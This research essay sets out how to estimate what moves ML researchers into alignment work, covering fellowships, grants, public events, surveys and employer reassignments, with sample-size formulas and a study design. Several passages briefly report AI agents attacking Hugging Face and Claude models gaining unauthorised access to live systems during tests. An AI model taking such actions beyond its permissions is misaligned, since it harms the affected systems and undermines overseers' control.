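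In the earlier example of matched researchers, all the fellows but only 3% of the others were strongly interested, and interest raised the chance of switching by 38 points. The formula gives an error of 37 points, which is the difference between the matched estimate of 57 and the true effect of 20.

The same formula gives a more reassuring result when fellows are compared with near-misses. If 75% of fellows and 60% of near-misses switch, and inclination again raises the chance of switching by 38 points, inclination could explain the whole 15-point gap only if the share of inclined people were about 40 points higher among the fellows. A difference that large seems unlikely because both groups applied to the same programme, but even a 15-point difference in that share would explain more than a third of the gap.

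The analyst can gauge how much an unrecorded trait might bias the estimate by leaving out one recorded sign of interest, such as earlier applications to alignment programmes, and seeing how far the estimate moves. If it moves by 4 points, an unrecorded trait of similar strength could move it by about another 4. If programmes will share reviewers' scores for commitment, the analyst can use them to judge more directly how much the groups differ.

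### How many people a study needs

Even a study with a perfect comparison group can miss a real effect if it has too few people. Its power is the chance that it finds a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. For comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

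n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. If 60% of near-misses and 75% of fellows end up in safety work, the study needs about 150 people in each group. It needs about 2,300 people per group to distinguish a yearly switching rate of 1% from one of 2%.

The smallest fellowship cohorts have about 12 people. Even if all 12 fellows switched, and 12 near-misses each had a 60% chance of switching, a standard exact test would find a significant difference only 56% of the time. With a cohort of 120, about the size of MATS's in summer 2026, and an equally large comparison group, a study can reliably detect a rise from 60% to about 77%. Tripling the number of near-misses would lower the smallest detectable difference from 17 points to about 13, though the additional near-misses would resemble the fellows less.

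Small studies can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. With 30 fellows and 30 near-misses, observed rates of 75% and 60% give a 95% interval from about −8 to +38 points, so the result is compatible with slight harm and with a very large benefit. It isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the fellowship doesn't work. In a study of this size, only a gap of about 23 points or more would be significant, so if the true effect is 15 points, every such study that reports a significant benefit will exaggerate it.

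A programme with 12 fellows per cohort needs 13 cohorts to reach 150, which would take more than six years at two cohorts a year. It would do better to pool its records with those of other programmes. The analysis should compare fellows with near-misses from the same programme and round, then average the differences. Putting everyone into one group would mix the effect of attending with differences between the programmes' applicants. Before looking at the results, the programmes would have to agree on what counts as a switch and when to measure it.

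Shared mentors increase the required sample size further. If each mentor has four fellows whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs about 1.3 times as many people, or 195 per group instead of 150.

Pooling records also shows which of one programme's near-misses went on to attend another. But the pooled estimate is an average across programmes, so it won't show which of them works best. If two programmes each had 150 fellows and 150 near-misses, researchers could reliably detect a difference between their effects only if it was at least about 21 percentage points.

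The requirement of 2,300 people per group is for a one-year study of the wider panel, where switching is rare. When switching is rare, power depends mostly on the number of switches, so a longer study needs fewer people. Over five years, yearly rates of 1% and 2% add up to about 5% and 10%, and about 470 people per group are enough if nobody leaves the panel. Classification errors increase the number needed. If 1% of the people who haven't switched are wrongly counted as switchers, a one-year study needs about 3,900 people per group instead of 2,300. Checking apparent switches by hand may therefore add as much power as recruiting many more researchers when switches are rare.

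## Funding offers

A fellowship gives a researcher a mentor and a few months of training. A research grant is for someone who can already run a project, and pays them to work on a topic the funder has chosen. Nobody seems to have measured how many ML researchers such offers have moved into alignment. The closest evidence comes from biomedicine, where *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists study.

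The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose their own topics for most of its grants. It also issues requests for applications, which reserve money for work on a particular disease, method or population. In a 2019 blog post, Myers gave opioid abuse therapy and childhood brain tumours as examples, and said each request usually provides $2 million to $3 million. A scientist who sees such a request has to decide whether a chance at the money is worth the trouble of changing direction.

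### Measuring the distance to a call

Myers compared each scientist's earlier abstracts with the text of each call, using the algorithm that suggests related articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The algorithm gives each term in a document a weight:

w = λ × √(1/f)

Here f is how common the term is across all documents, and λ depends on how often it appears in this one. The similarity of two documents is the sum, over all terms, of the term's weight in one multiplied by its weight in the other. The square root appears in both weights, so a shared term counts in proportion to 1/f. If "vaccine" is 50 times as common as "rhesus monkey" and both appear equally often in the two documents, sharing "rhesus monkey" adds 50 times as much to the similarity.

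This measure could detect moves between ML topics that the journal-based pivot size misses. But it is easier to manipulate, because an applicant can copy the wording of a funding call without changing her experiments.

Myers had NIH's application records as well as publications, so he could see when scientists tried to change direction but didn't get funding. He illustrates the size of a standard deviation of similarity with a scientist whose latest paper tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species is about one standard deviation closer to that paper than the average next project, a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus in rhesus monkeys. Most outsiders would call these the same kind of work. The move from image segmentation to misleading language models is presumably much larger.

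### Money against distance

The model treats a call as a market that scientists can enter. The chance that scientist i applies to call j is

P(apply) = α + σ × similarity + φ × money available + δ × expected competitors

with further terms for the scientist, the year and the part of NIH issuing the call. The ratio φ/σ gives the loss of similarity that a scientist will accept for a given increase in the money available, if the competition stays the same.

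Myers estimated the model on 20.2 million pairs of scientists and calls. The average chance of applying was 5.5 in 10,000, because most calls are irrelevant to most scientists. The coefficients from one of his specifications measure how much that chance changes when each variable rises by one standard deviation.

| Variable | Change per 10,000, ignoring competitors | Change per 10,000, allowing for competitors |
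|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the call | +16.2 | +17.5 |
| Money available | +2.4 | +4.1 |
| Expected competitors | not included | −4.8 |

Similarity therefore mattered about four times as much as money. In the other versions of this test that used standardised variables and allowed for competitors, the ratio ranged from about three to nearly six.

The estimated effect of money almost doubles when the model accounts for competition, because a larger sum also attracts more applicants, which lowers each one's chance of winning. A funder who doubled a budget and saw few new applicants might conclude that researchers don't care about money, when many didn't apply because they expected more competition.

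Myers couldn't use the actual number of applicants to measure how competition affects people's decisions to apply. If a call had some unrecorded attraction, it would raise both the number of applicants and each person's chance of applying, so competition would appear to encourage people. He instead predicted everyone's chance of applying from similarity and the money available, then, for each person, added up the predictions for everyone else. If four researchers have predicted chances of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the first expects 0.8 competitors and the last expects 1.3. He put these expected numbers into the model to get the final estimates.

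The method assumes that a rival's closeness to the topic affects a scientist's decision only by making that rival more likely to apply, and that no one person's decision noticeably affects the others. Both assumptions are reasonable for NIH, which has about 140,000 potential applicants. But likely applicants in alignment often know each other, so a professor might stay out because a well-known group has said it will apply, or might join that group's proposal.

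The response also depends strongly on being very close to the topic, which averages don't show. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So most people who answer a call for alignment research will probably come from the few ML topics nearest to it.

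Award sizes also suggest that changing direction is difficult for scientists. If it weren't, they would crowd into any call that paid better than an ordinary grant until the advantage disappeared. Comparing awards to the same scientist, Myers found that targeted grants paid about 22% more in the first year and 12% more in total. Some of this premium may compensate for other drawbacks. For example, rejected applicants can't resubmit to a targeted call, though they can revise the proposal for an ordinary competition.

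### One million dollars or four

The published abstract reports only that a small change of direction takes substantial expected funding. According to the article's appendix, a scientist needs about four times the expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to her earlier work. Expected funding is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it, so doubling both would be enough.

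A draft abstract of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the fourfold increase as "an extra $1 million per year". That implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year, a little below the average first-year award of about $400,000 in the published appendix's comparison of grants.

In a 2019 blog post, Myers instead wrote that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change. This is probably the same estimate in different units. In *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, Dinerstein (2019) equates one standard deviation in the draft with a topic that is "30% less" similar, and says these grants typically last four years. An extra $1 million a year for four years comes to $4 million.

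*The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024), a set of course slides, puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding changes similarity by about 1%. A fourfold increase in funding is a rise of 300%, which would again change similarity by about 30%. These figures describe small moves within biomedicine, and using them to estimate the cost of a complete change of subject, such as from virology to economics, would be guesswork.

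### What winners worked on afterwards

To measure how the grants affected later research, Myers had to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the people who won it. NIH reviewers score an application alongside others in the same area of science, but the money comes from institutes that mostly specialise in particular diseases. Two equally good proposals can have different chances of being funded because one institute has more money or less competition that year. Myers used these differences to estimate the effect of winning.

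Winners of targeted grants published more than unsuccessful applicants, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. The average impact factor (a citation-based measure) of the journals they published in rose by about 7% with all controls included, the same as for winners of ordinary grants. According to the published abstract, targeted calls may also attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the calls' extra cost.

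In the 2019 blog post, Myers wrote that the changes in both output and direction faded after four to five years, and suggested that a lasting change might take much larger sums. But in his 2024 slides, he answered "yes" to the question of whether redirections persist. Perhaps he considered a change that lasts through much of a four-year grant temporary in the post and persistent in the slides. Neither source shows that scientists stayed in the new area for the rest of their careers.

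The comparison also misses any change that the call itself caused in both winners and losers, which an alignment funder would want to know about. The losers had read the call and written a proposal for it, so some may have moved towards the topic even without the money. Comparing them with the winners measures only what the money added for people who applied.

A panel study of ML researchers should measure persistence by the work they began after the grant ended. Because papers appear months after the work, a simple approach is to ignore those from the first year after the grant, then record how much of a researcher's output over the next three years is on safety. Whether she won another safety grant also matters, because staying in safety only while funded is different from staying without further support.

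### Longer, larger and interrupted grants

Funders can also vary the length of a grant. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of US academics how a hypothetical grant, with terms varied at random, would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on people without tenure. Myers and Tham suggest that job security and long grants complement each other. An assistant professor with a five-year grant, for example, may still face a tenure decision in year three.

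Longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed, which suggests that scientists race partly to secure resources. But the effects on strategy were small, and most respondents would give up little money for a longer grant. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than how recipients work.

Because the researchers assigned the terms at random, selection can't explain the differences between the answers. But the respondents were planning how to use imaginary money, and they could take more risks without changing subject. A funder could use the same method to ask ML researchers how likely they would be to start an alignment project for $100,000 over one year or $400,000 over four. Following these respondents for several years would show whether those who said they would move were more likely to do so when they received a real offer.

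The evidence is stronger on what happens when funding is interrupted. Tham, Staudt, Perlman and Cheng (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked university payrolls to tax and census records to follow people whose laboratories waited more than 30 days for NIH to renew a grant. In laboratories with only one major NIH grant, the delay made workers 3 percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to no longer have a job in the United States. About half of these people seem to have left the country for good, and they became far less likely to publish. Those who kept working in the US earned about 20% less than similar people whose funding had continued. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who depend most on a supervisor's grant, had especially large losses.

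These people lost support they already had, so their experience doesn't show how many newcomers the same money would attract. It does suggest that a short grant followed by a gap could cause a new alignment researcher to leave. A panel study should therefore record when each award was made, when the funding ended, and whether more was available. Otherwise, analysts may attribute a departure to weak interest when a late renewal caused it.

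### Money for safety research

In his 2019 post, Myers wrote that he knew of no grant meant simply to help scientists change the focus of their laboratories. AI safety funders have since come closer to offering one. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has a career development and transition funding programme that can pay for study or a period of exploration by people who want to work on catastrophic risks but don't yet have a research project to propose.

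Other offers pay for research:

| Programme | Sum announced | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research, 2025 | About $40 million over five months | From computing credits to starting a new organisation, across 21 research areas |
| Alignment Project, UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | £15 million at launch | £50,000 to £1 million per project, with access to computing |
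| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023–24 | $10 million | $100,000 to $2 million for laboratories, non-profits and individuals; $150,000 for a graduate student's year |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, 2026 cohorts | No total announced | Four months at $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing |

The programmes differ in whom they try to reach and what they offer. OpenAI said that applicants needed no experience of alignment and that it particularly wanted people new to the field. The Alignment Project sought ideas from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, so many of its potential recipients would be missing from a panel of ML authors. Anthropic's fellows work with its researchers on projects that can lead to a job, so the programme combines a grant with training and recruitment.

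None of these funders appears to have published what share of its recipients had worked on safety before, or what its rejected applicants did next. An analyst could match lists of funded projects to the recipients' earlier papers, but would need the funders' help to identify applicants who narrowly missed funding.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, three months after applications for the team's grants closed. The grant recipients would be interesting to follow, because many held a single grant from a programme that didn't become a regular source of money. If they kept publishing on alignment, other funders or their own interest must have sustained the work.

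### Redirected, already committed or relabelled

A safety grant can bring in a researcher who would otherwise have worked on something else, support one who was already working on safety, or pay for an existing project that its author has redescribed to fit the call for proposals. An analyst can distinguish these cases by combining the funder's application records with the panel data.

In a hypothetical funding call, 50 applicants receive grants and 50 narrowly miss out. In each group, 20 people had already published on safety and 30 had not. Three years later, 18 of the 30 recipients who were new to safety count as having switched to it, compared with 9 of the 30 near-misses, a gap of 30 percentage points. Experts then compare the experiments in the switchers' earlier and later papers without knowing who received a grant. They find that 5 of the 18 recipients and 2 of the 9 near-misses are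 still doing their old work under a new name. That leaves 13 real switches among recipients and 7 among near-misses, so the grants redirected 6 people and the gap falls to 20 points.

For the 20 people in each group who already worked on safety, the study should measure whether they stayed in the field and how much they produced, rather than whether they switched. If 19 recipients are still in the field after three years, against 15 near-misses, the grants kept 4 people who would have left. The grants may also have helped the other recipients do more or better research.

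If the average grant was $300,000, the programme spent $15 million, or $2.5 million for each of the 6 people it redirected. This isn't comparable with Myers's $4 million, which is an estimate of what a scientist would have to expect before accepting a change of a given size. The $2.5 million includes money for people who would have switched without a grant and for people who were already in the field. It also leaves out the 4 people the grants retained and the research that everyone did.

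An analyst could look for relabelling by measuring how closely a proposal's introduction resembles the call and how closely its experiments resemble the applicant's old papers, then pass suspicious cases to the experts. Some honest projects will also look suspicious, since a researcher may have found a real safety use for a method she already knew. The experts have to judge whether the new question changed the research.

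Myers's entry model would be harder to apply to alignment. Everyone considering a given funding call is offered the same money, so an analyst can estimate the money's effect only by comparing calls. NIH has issued many calls, but alignment has had only a few large ones, which also differed in topic, date and terms. If the largest drew more applicants, the analyst couldn't tell whether the money had attracted them.

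A funder could avoid this by inviting a random sample of ML researchers to apply, or by offering randomly chosen groups different sums. The sample should include only people whose work is fairly close to the call. If researchers in general applied as rarely as in Myers's data, and an invitation doubled their chance of applying, the study would need about 43,000 people in each group for 80% power. Among researchers close enough to the call to have a 2% chance of applying without an invitation, it would need about 1,100 per group.

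Changes in a funder's budget allow a cheaper comparison, similar to the one Myers used to study NIH winners. If a programme can fund 30 projects in one round and 60 in the next, applicants ranked 31st to 60th are rejected in the first round and funded in the second. These two groups are comparable if the quality of applications hasn't changed much, which reviewers can check by rescoring a sample from both rounds together.

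### Why the price may differ in machine learning

NIH scientists choose mainly between one grant and another, while many ML researchers can also take a job at a company. A professor with a secure salary who wins a grant gains students, equipment and time. A researcher with a company offer of $400,000 a year gives up $250,000 a year if she takes a grant that pays her $150,000, even if the grant also covers her computing. For a PhD student on a modest stipend, the same grant might be a large pay rise. The sum needed to move someone therefore depends on her other offers as well as on how far her current work is from alignment.

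Myers's model assumes that the value of a scientist's alternatives is fixed after controlling for the person, the year and the other recorded characteristics. This assumption is much harder to defend in ML, where a successful paper or a new kind of model can change a researcher's market value within months. Companies may also make their best offers to people who know how to train language models, and these people are among those closest to alignment. Their expertise would make it easier to move into alignment, but would also increase the salary they gave up by moving.

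A researcher's interest in safety also affects how much money it takes to recruit her. In his slides, Myers describes economist Scott Stern's model, in which the value of a job to a scientist is its wage plus whatever she would pay for the chance to do science. By the same reasoning, someone who values working on safety at $100,000 a year will accept an alignment job that pays $80,000 less than her alternative, while someone who doesn't care about safety will refuse it. A modest grant will therefore attract mostly people who already wanted to do the work, and a larger one will also attract people drawn by the money. Those who already wanted to do the work may be more likely to stay after the grant ends, but the grant is also less likely to have caused their switch.

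Other differences suggest that it takes less money to get ML researchers to change topics. Myers mentions that a single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000, whereas ML researchers can often reuse their computers and code for a new topic. Some companies also pay well for safety work, so moving into alignment can raise a researcher's income.

The timing of funding calls could make safety grants look more effective than they are. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls largely to fill gaps in the agency's funding, and he found no sign that the calls followed topics already gaining popularity. Safety funders, by contrast, have expanded their programmes while interest in AI risk was rising throughout ML. Comparing the years before and after a safety call would therefore count researchers who came because of that interest as recruited by the grants.

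Industry jobs can also bias the comparison with near-misses. A rejected applicant might do unpublished safety work at a company while the grant keeps a similar applicant at a university. A study based only on papers would then wrongly credit the grant with making the funded applicant an alignment researcher, when it had only determined where she worked.

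## Public events and warnings

Practically everyone in ML heard about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the May 2023 statement in which many prominent AI scientists said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Each was a salience shock, an event that suddenly makes AI risk more prominent to researchers. Unlike a grant, which reaches only some researchers, a salience shock reaches nearly everyone at once, so there is no untreated group from which to estimate what researchers would have done without it.

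Comparing the years before and after each event doesn't solve this, because the number of safety papers was already rising before most of these events and much else changed at the same time.

### Comparing people by exposure

Although researchers all heard the same news, it mattered more to some people's work than to others'. A panel can compare people who were more and less exposed to an event, provided the analyst measures exposure using only facts from before it happened. The regression is a variant of the one for fellowships:

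Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β(Eᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Eᵢ is 1 for people with high exposure and 0 for everyone else, and Postₜ is 1 after the event. The person and year effects work as before. β is how much more the outcome changed among highly exposed people than among the rest.

This can't give the event's total effect, because the year effect absorbs any effect shared by everyone. Suppose an event raises the chance of switching by 3 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of researchers and by 1 point among the others. The average effect is 1.4 points, but β, the difference between the two groups, is 2 points. An analyst who counted only those 2 points among the most exposed fifth would estimate the average effect at 0.4 points, less than a third of the true figure.

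Researchers' exposure to a public event is easiest to measure by research topic. ChatGPT, for example, mattered more to researchers who studied language models than to those who proved theorems about sampling. Exposure also depends on employer, since staff at a company involved in an incident learn more about it, but the company may also order them to work on something else.

A third possibility is to study researchers who had written papers with a signatory of the 2023 statement, since they probably heard more about it and took it more seriously. But they were probably also closer to safety research to begin with. It would be fairer to compare them with people who had written papers with equally prominent safety researchers who didn't sign, and to check whether the two groups were moving into alignment at similar rates before May 2023.

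In *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall*, Li, Dinh and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT's release in a difference-in-differences study comparing 59,293 papers about large language models with about 71,000 other ML papers and 73,000 papers from other fields. After the release, the diversity of co-authors' institutions and departments increased more for the language model papers than for the others in several fields. Because the study grouped papers rather than people, a researcher who took up language models because of ChatGPT appears in the language model group only after the release, so a change in who wrote the papers could explain part of the result. A panel would instead group people by what they were working on in October 2022 and keep them in those groups.

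### Concern, tools, money and jobs

ChatGPT made some researchers more worried about AI, but it also gave them a new tool and a new subject to study. Companies soon wanted more people who understood language models, and funders announced new safety grants. If language researchers then switched to safety work faster than theorists, any of these changes could be the reason.

An analyst can estimate how much new tools matter by comparing safety papers with other papers on language models. Suppose a group of researchers wrote 50 papers on language models before the event, including 5 on safety, and 80 afterwards, including 9 on safety. Had safety's share stayed at 10%, they would have written 8 safety papers afterwards. So 3 of the 4 additional safety papers came with the general growth in language model research, and 1 came from safety's larger share. This estimate is rough, since some people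 may have taken up language models because they were worried about them.

The effects of money and jobs are harder to separate from the effect of concern because the event may have helped create the funding and openings. If ChatGPT led a funder to offer safety grants, and the grants led researchers to switch, ChatGPT caused those switches, but not by worrying the researchers. Excluding grant winners wouldn't isolate the effect of concern, because the most concerned people are probably the most likely to apply. A panel should record the date of every grant, job offer and first safety submission. If most switchers submitted their first safety paper before any call for proposals or job opening they could have applied for, money and jobs are unlikely to explain most of the switching.

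The panel should also ask its members every year how concerned they are about AI risk. Asking them after an event to recall what they thought beforehand is a poor substitute.

### Who moves into AI

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, from October 2026, covers a much broader move, from the rest of computer science into AI. Its data on 3.7 million authors run from 1990 to 2025, including the years after AlexNet, the Transformer (the 2017 network design behind most current language models) and the arrival of large language models. It counts a migration whenever an author's main subfield differs from the one in the previous year they published.

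About 494,000 of the 918,862 migrations (53.81%) ended in AI. The other 424,000 either left AI or went between systems and theory. AI's net gain was therefore at least 70,000 moves, and probably more, but moves out of AI offset many of the moves in.

A migration doesn't have to be permanent, so someone who publishes one paper a year and alternates between AI and databases counts as moving into AI every other year.

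The study also estimated who was most likely to move into AI. The chance peaked 31.8 years after a researcher's first publication, a measure the paper calls "age", and at the 82nd percentile of earlier publication output. The paper describes the typical migrant as mid-career and moderately established, but someone who first published at 25 would be almost 57 at the peak, which most people would call late career.

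The finding on status depends on how the study measures it. If a regression contains a characteristic x with coefficient b₁ and its square with coefficient b₂, the predicted chance peaks at

x = −b₁ / (2b₂)

With publications as the measure, the coefficients on the linear and squared terms are 1.083 and −0.658, which puts the peak at the reported 0.82. With citations, they are 0.490 and −0.150, which puts the peak at 1.63, or the 163rd percentile. Percentiles stop at 100, so on this measure the chance of moving into AI keeps rising up to the most cited researchers. The paper treats the two versions as agreeing because the squared term is negative in both.

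Two other problems could distort the age results. OpenAlex profiles that wrongly merge two people are likely to show both a long career and a change of subject. The researchers checked 100 authors by hand and found 96% accuracy, but errors may be more common among those who appear to have changed fields. The regression, as described, also doesn't exclude people already in AI, who can't move into it. If young researchers are more likely to start in AI, including these people would make the young look reluctant to move.

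The other results are easier to interpret. Each additional year of publishing in the same subfield was associated with about 18% lower odds of moving into AI, and each year without a publication with about 6% higher odds. A panel of potential alignment researchers should record both, since a gap in publications may mean a researcher is changing direction.

None of this measures the effect of a breakthrough. The regression has year effects, so it compares people within the same year, and it has no group that was less exposed to ChatGPT or AlexNet. To find out whether older researchers responded more to ChatGPT, the study would have to estimate the effect of age separately before and after its release, among people with different exposure. The study also can't show who moved into alignment, because it only tracks moves into AI as a whole. It counts a database researcher who starts generating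 images as a migrant, but not a vision researcher who takes up alignment.

### Changing researchers' minds

The most detailed evidence on persuading ML researchers predates ChatGPT. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Almost all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading ML conferences. Gates presented arguments that highly intelligent systems might not do what their designers intended and might have reasons to avoid being shut off, then asked what the researchers thought.

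Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, report that 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 people with a recorded answer about whether they would work on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. The share among all 97 would probably have been lower, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Others said the problem wasn't theirs to solve or that they would need to see examples in current systems.

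Gates followed up with 86 people five to six months later, and 82 replied (*Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates, 2023). Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about 12 people, said it led them to do something new at work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. People could answer the follow-up question only with yes or no, so the new action could have been anything from reading a paper to starting a project.

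The interviews had no comparison group, and some of these people might have changed their minds in 2022 anyway as language models improved. They were also unusual in agreeing to talk, as Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors accepted the invitation. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so interest in the subject probably had less influence on who accepted than it would have on who applies for a fellowship.

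Whether a researcher found the arguments convincing didn't help predict whether the interview would have a lasting effect. When asked about alignment work, researchers wanted a concrete problem close to what they already did. This fits Myers's finding that when scientists decided whether to apply for grants, similarity to their earlier work mattered more than money. A warning may therefore have little effect on someone who agrees with it but can't see how her own skills would help.

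Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also ran a small experiment as part of a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, after emailing 1,090 people. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article on AI that didn't mention extinction or human-level AI. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading.

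Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results suggest that five minutes of reading doesn't change most experts' views dramatically. They don't show what months of news coverage would do, or whether any change would last.

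Before the reading, 77% of Field's respondents already agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people generally overstated these risks. In the same year, only 6.4% of the papers Silva and Oduro counted were about safety. The two samples differ, and people more interested in safety may have been more likely to answer the survey, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it. Many researchers evidently think someone should work on these risks but don't do so themselves.

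*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, using survey data from 2022, found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more concerned about AI risk than senior researchers. In the study of migration into AI, however, the youngest researchers were the least likely to move. The studies cover different years, and moving into AI is different from moving into alignment, but an analyst shouldn't assume that the groups most concerned about AI will also be the most likely to switch.

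Arkose, a non-profit that tried to bring experienced ML professionals into safety research, came closer to measuring changes in work. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-on-one calls with 311 people, 179 of whom it had found by emailing authors at leading ML conferences. When it announced that it was closing for lack of funding, Arkose reported that 78% of those who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The 52% who gave feedback did so immediately after the call, before they could have done much. Arkose also sent people a form six months later asking what they had done since. It said they had taken a variety of concrete actions, but for privacy reasons it didn't publish all of its analysis.

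An organisation like this could run a much better test at little cost. It could invite more people than it has time to call, then randomly choose which of those who accept get a call now and which wait a year. Both groups would have wanted a call, so a difference in what they worked on during that year would be due to the call or to having to wait for it. Randomising the invitations instead would require far more people. If 5% of those invited accept, and a call raises their chance of switching by 10 percentage points, the invitation raises the average chance by only half a point.

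A panel should record each person's opinions and work separately, so that analysts can test whether people who became more concerned in one year were more likely to begin safety work in the next. If they weren't, a campaign that changed thousands of opinions might add very few people to the field.

### Switches decided by employers

Some researchers start safety work because their employer tells them to. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. At the end of August, it said it had moved about 150 product engineers to other work. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes this as a temporary move to security, reliability and privacy work during an earlier company-wide push. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*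 describes it as a new secondment, mainly to security. An analyst would need the actual dates before concluding that the disclosures caused the move.

Most of these engineers probably wouldn't be in a panel of ML researchers, because product engineers seldom publish. Their new work may not be safety work either. The definition used here includes stopping a model from escaping its testing environment, but not ordinary security such as protecting customers' data.

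In a later case, closer to research, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was precautionary and that no incident had prompted it. If so, an analyst who counted these employees as responding to the events of July would be wrong about who made the decision and why.

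For each move within a company, the panel should record who decided on it, the start and end dates, and whether the new work is alignment, other safety work or ordinary security. Companies often ask for volunteers, so the record of who decided needs a third category besides the employer and the researcher. If the employer decided, the move should count as a separate outcome from a switch until the assignment ends. If the researcher is still doing safety work a year after she was free to return to her old job, or takes a safety job elsewhere, the move should count as a switch from then on, with the assignment recorded as its origin.

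Suppose 1,000 panel members work at AI companies, and 40 of them start safety work in the year after an incident. If one company reassigned 30 of the 40, then 4% of the 1,000 moved into safety work but only 1% chose to. A funder who wants to know how much safety work is under way needs the 4% figure, while the 1% figure is a better guide to whether the incident changed researchers' own plans. The 30 reassignments also came from a single company decision, so the analyst shouldn't treat them as 30 independent responses.

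Employers can also move people out of safety work. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, and any members who went to other projects would have seemed to be losing interest in safety unless the panel recorded the reason.

### A design for the events of July 2026

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to July 11–13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the company reported three incidents of its own on July 30, and that the UK AI Security Institute reported another involving a Claude model on August 4. Because papers take months to write, a study can't use them to separate the effects of announcements less than three weeks apart, and should treat the announcements as one event beginning on July 16.

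The panel would include people with at least three papers at the main ML conferences between July 2023 and June 2026, none of them on safety. The exposed group would be those who had worked on AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions by themselves. The comparison group would be people who had studied language models but not agents, for example in translation or summarisation. Both groups had access to similar models and could apply for many of the same jobs, but the attack involved the kind of system that the exposed group builds. Whether someone uses Hugging Face's website wouldn't work as a measure of exposure, because so many ML researchers do. The analysis should treat staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face separately, since their employers may have reassigned them.

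The outcome is a lasting switch to safety work. A researcher counts if she publishes at least two safety papers in 2027 and 2028, at least one of them in 2028, and they make up at least half of her output. A researcher who publishes little also counts if she chose a safety job and, at the end of 2028, has held it for at least a year. A single paper on containing agents isn't enough, nor is signing a letter or working on an assignment that her employer could end at any time.

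Papers from the rest of 2026 shouldn't count, because researchers will have started many of them before the attack. ICLR, a large ML conference, usually has its submission deadline in late September, about ten weeks after the disclosure, so its 2026 submissions can serve as a rough placebo test. If the number of safety papers from agent researchers had already risen much more since earlier years than the number from the comparison group, agent researchers were probably moving towards safety before July.

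| When | What an analyst could read |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Placebo test on papers submitted in September 2026 |
| Autumn 2027 | First safety papers, from January to June 2027 |
| Spring 2029 | Lasting switches over 2027 and 2028 |

The autumn 2027 reading could show whether more people had tried safety research, but not whether they had stayed with it. The main result could come in spring 2029 at the earliest, which allows a few months for databases to add the last papers of 2028.

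Since nobody in the panel has switched at the start, the study needs an earlier cohort to show how the two groups usually differ. The analyst could apply the same rules three years earlier, choosing people by their papers up to June 2023 and counting lasting switches in 2024 and 2025. The results might look like this:

| Group | Switched, 2023 cohort | Switched, 2026 cohort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
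| Agent researchers | 4% | 9% | 5 points |
| Other language model researchers | 3% | 5% | 2 points |

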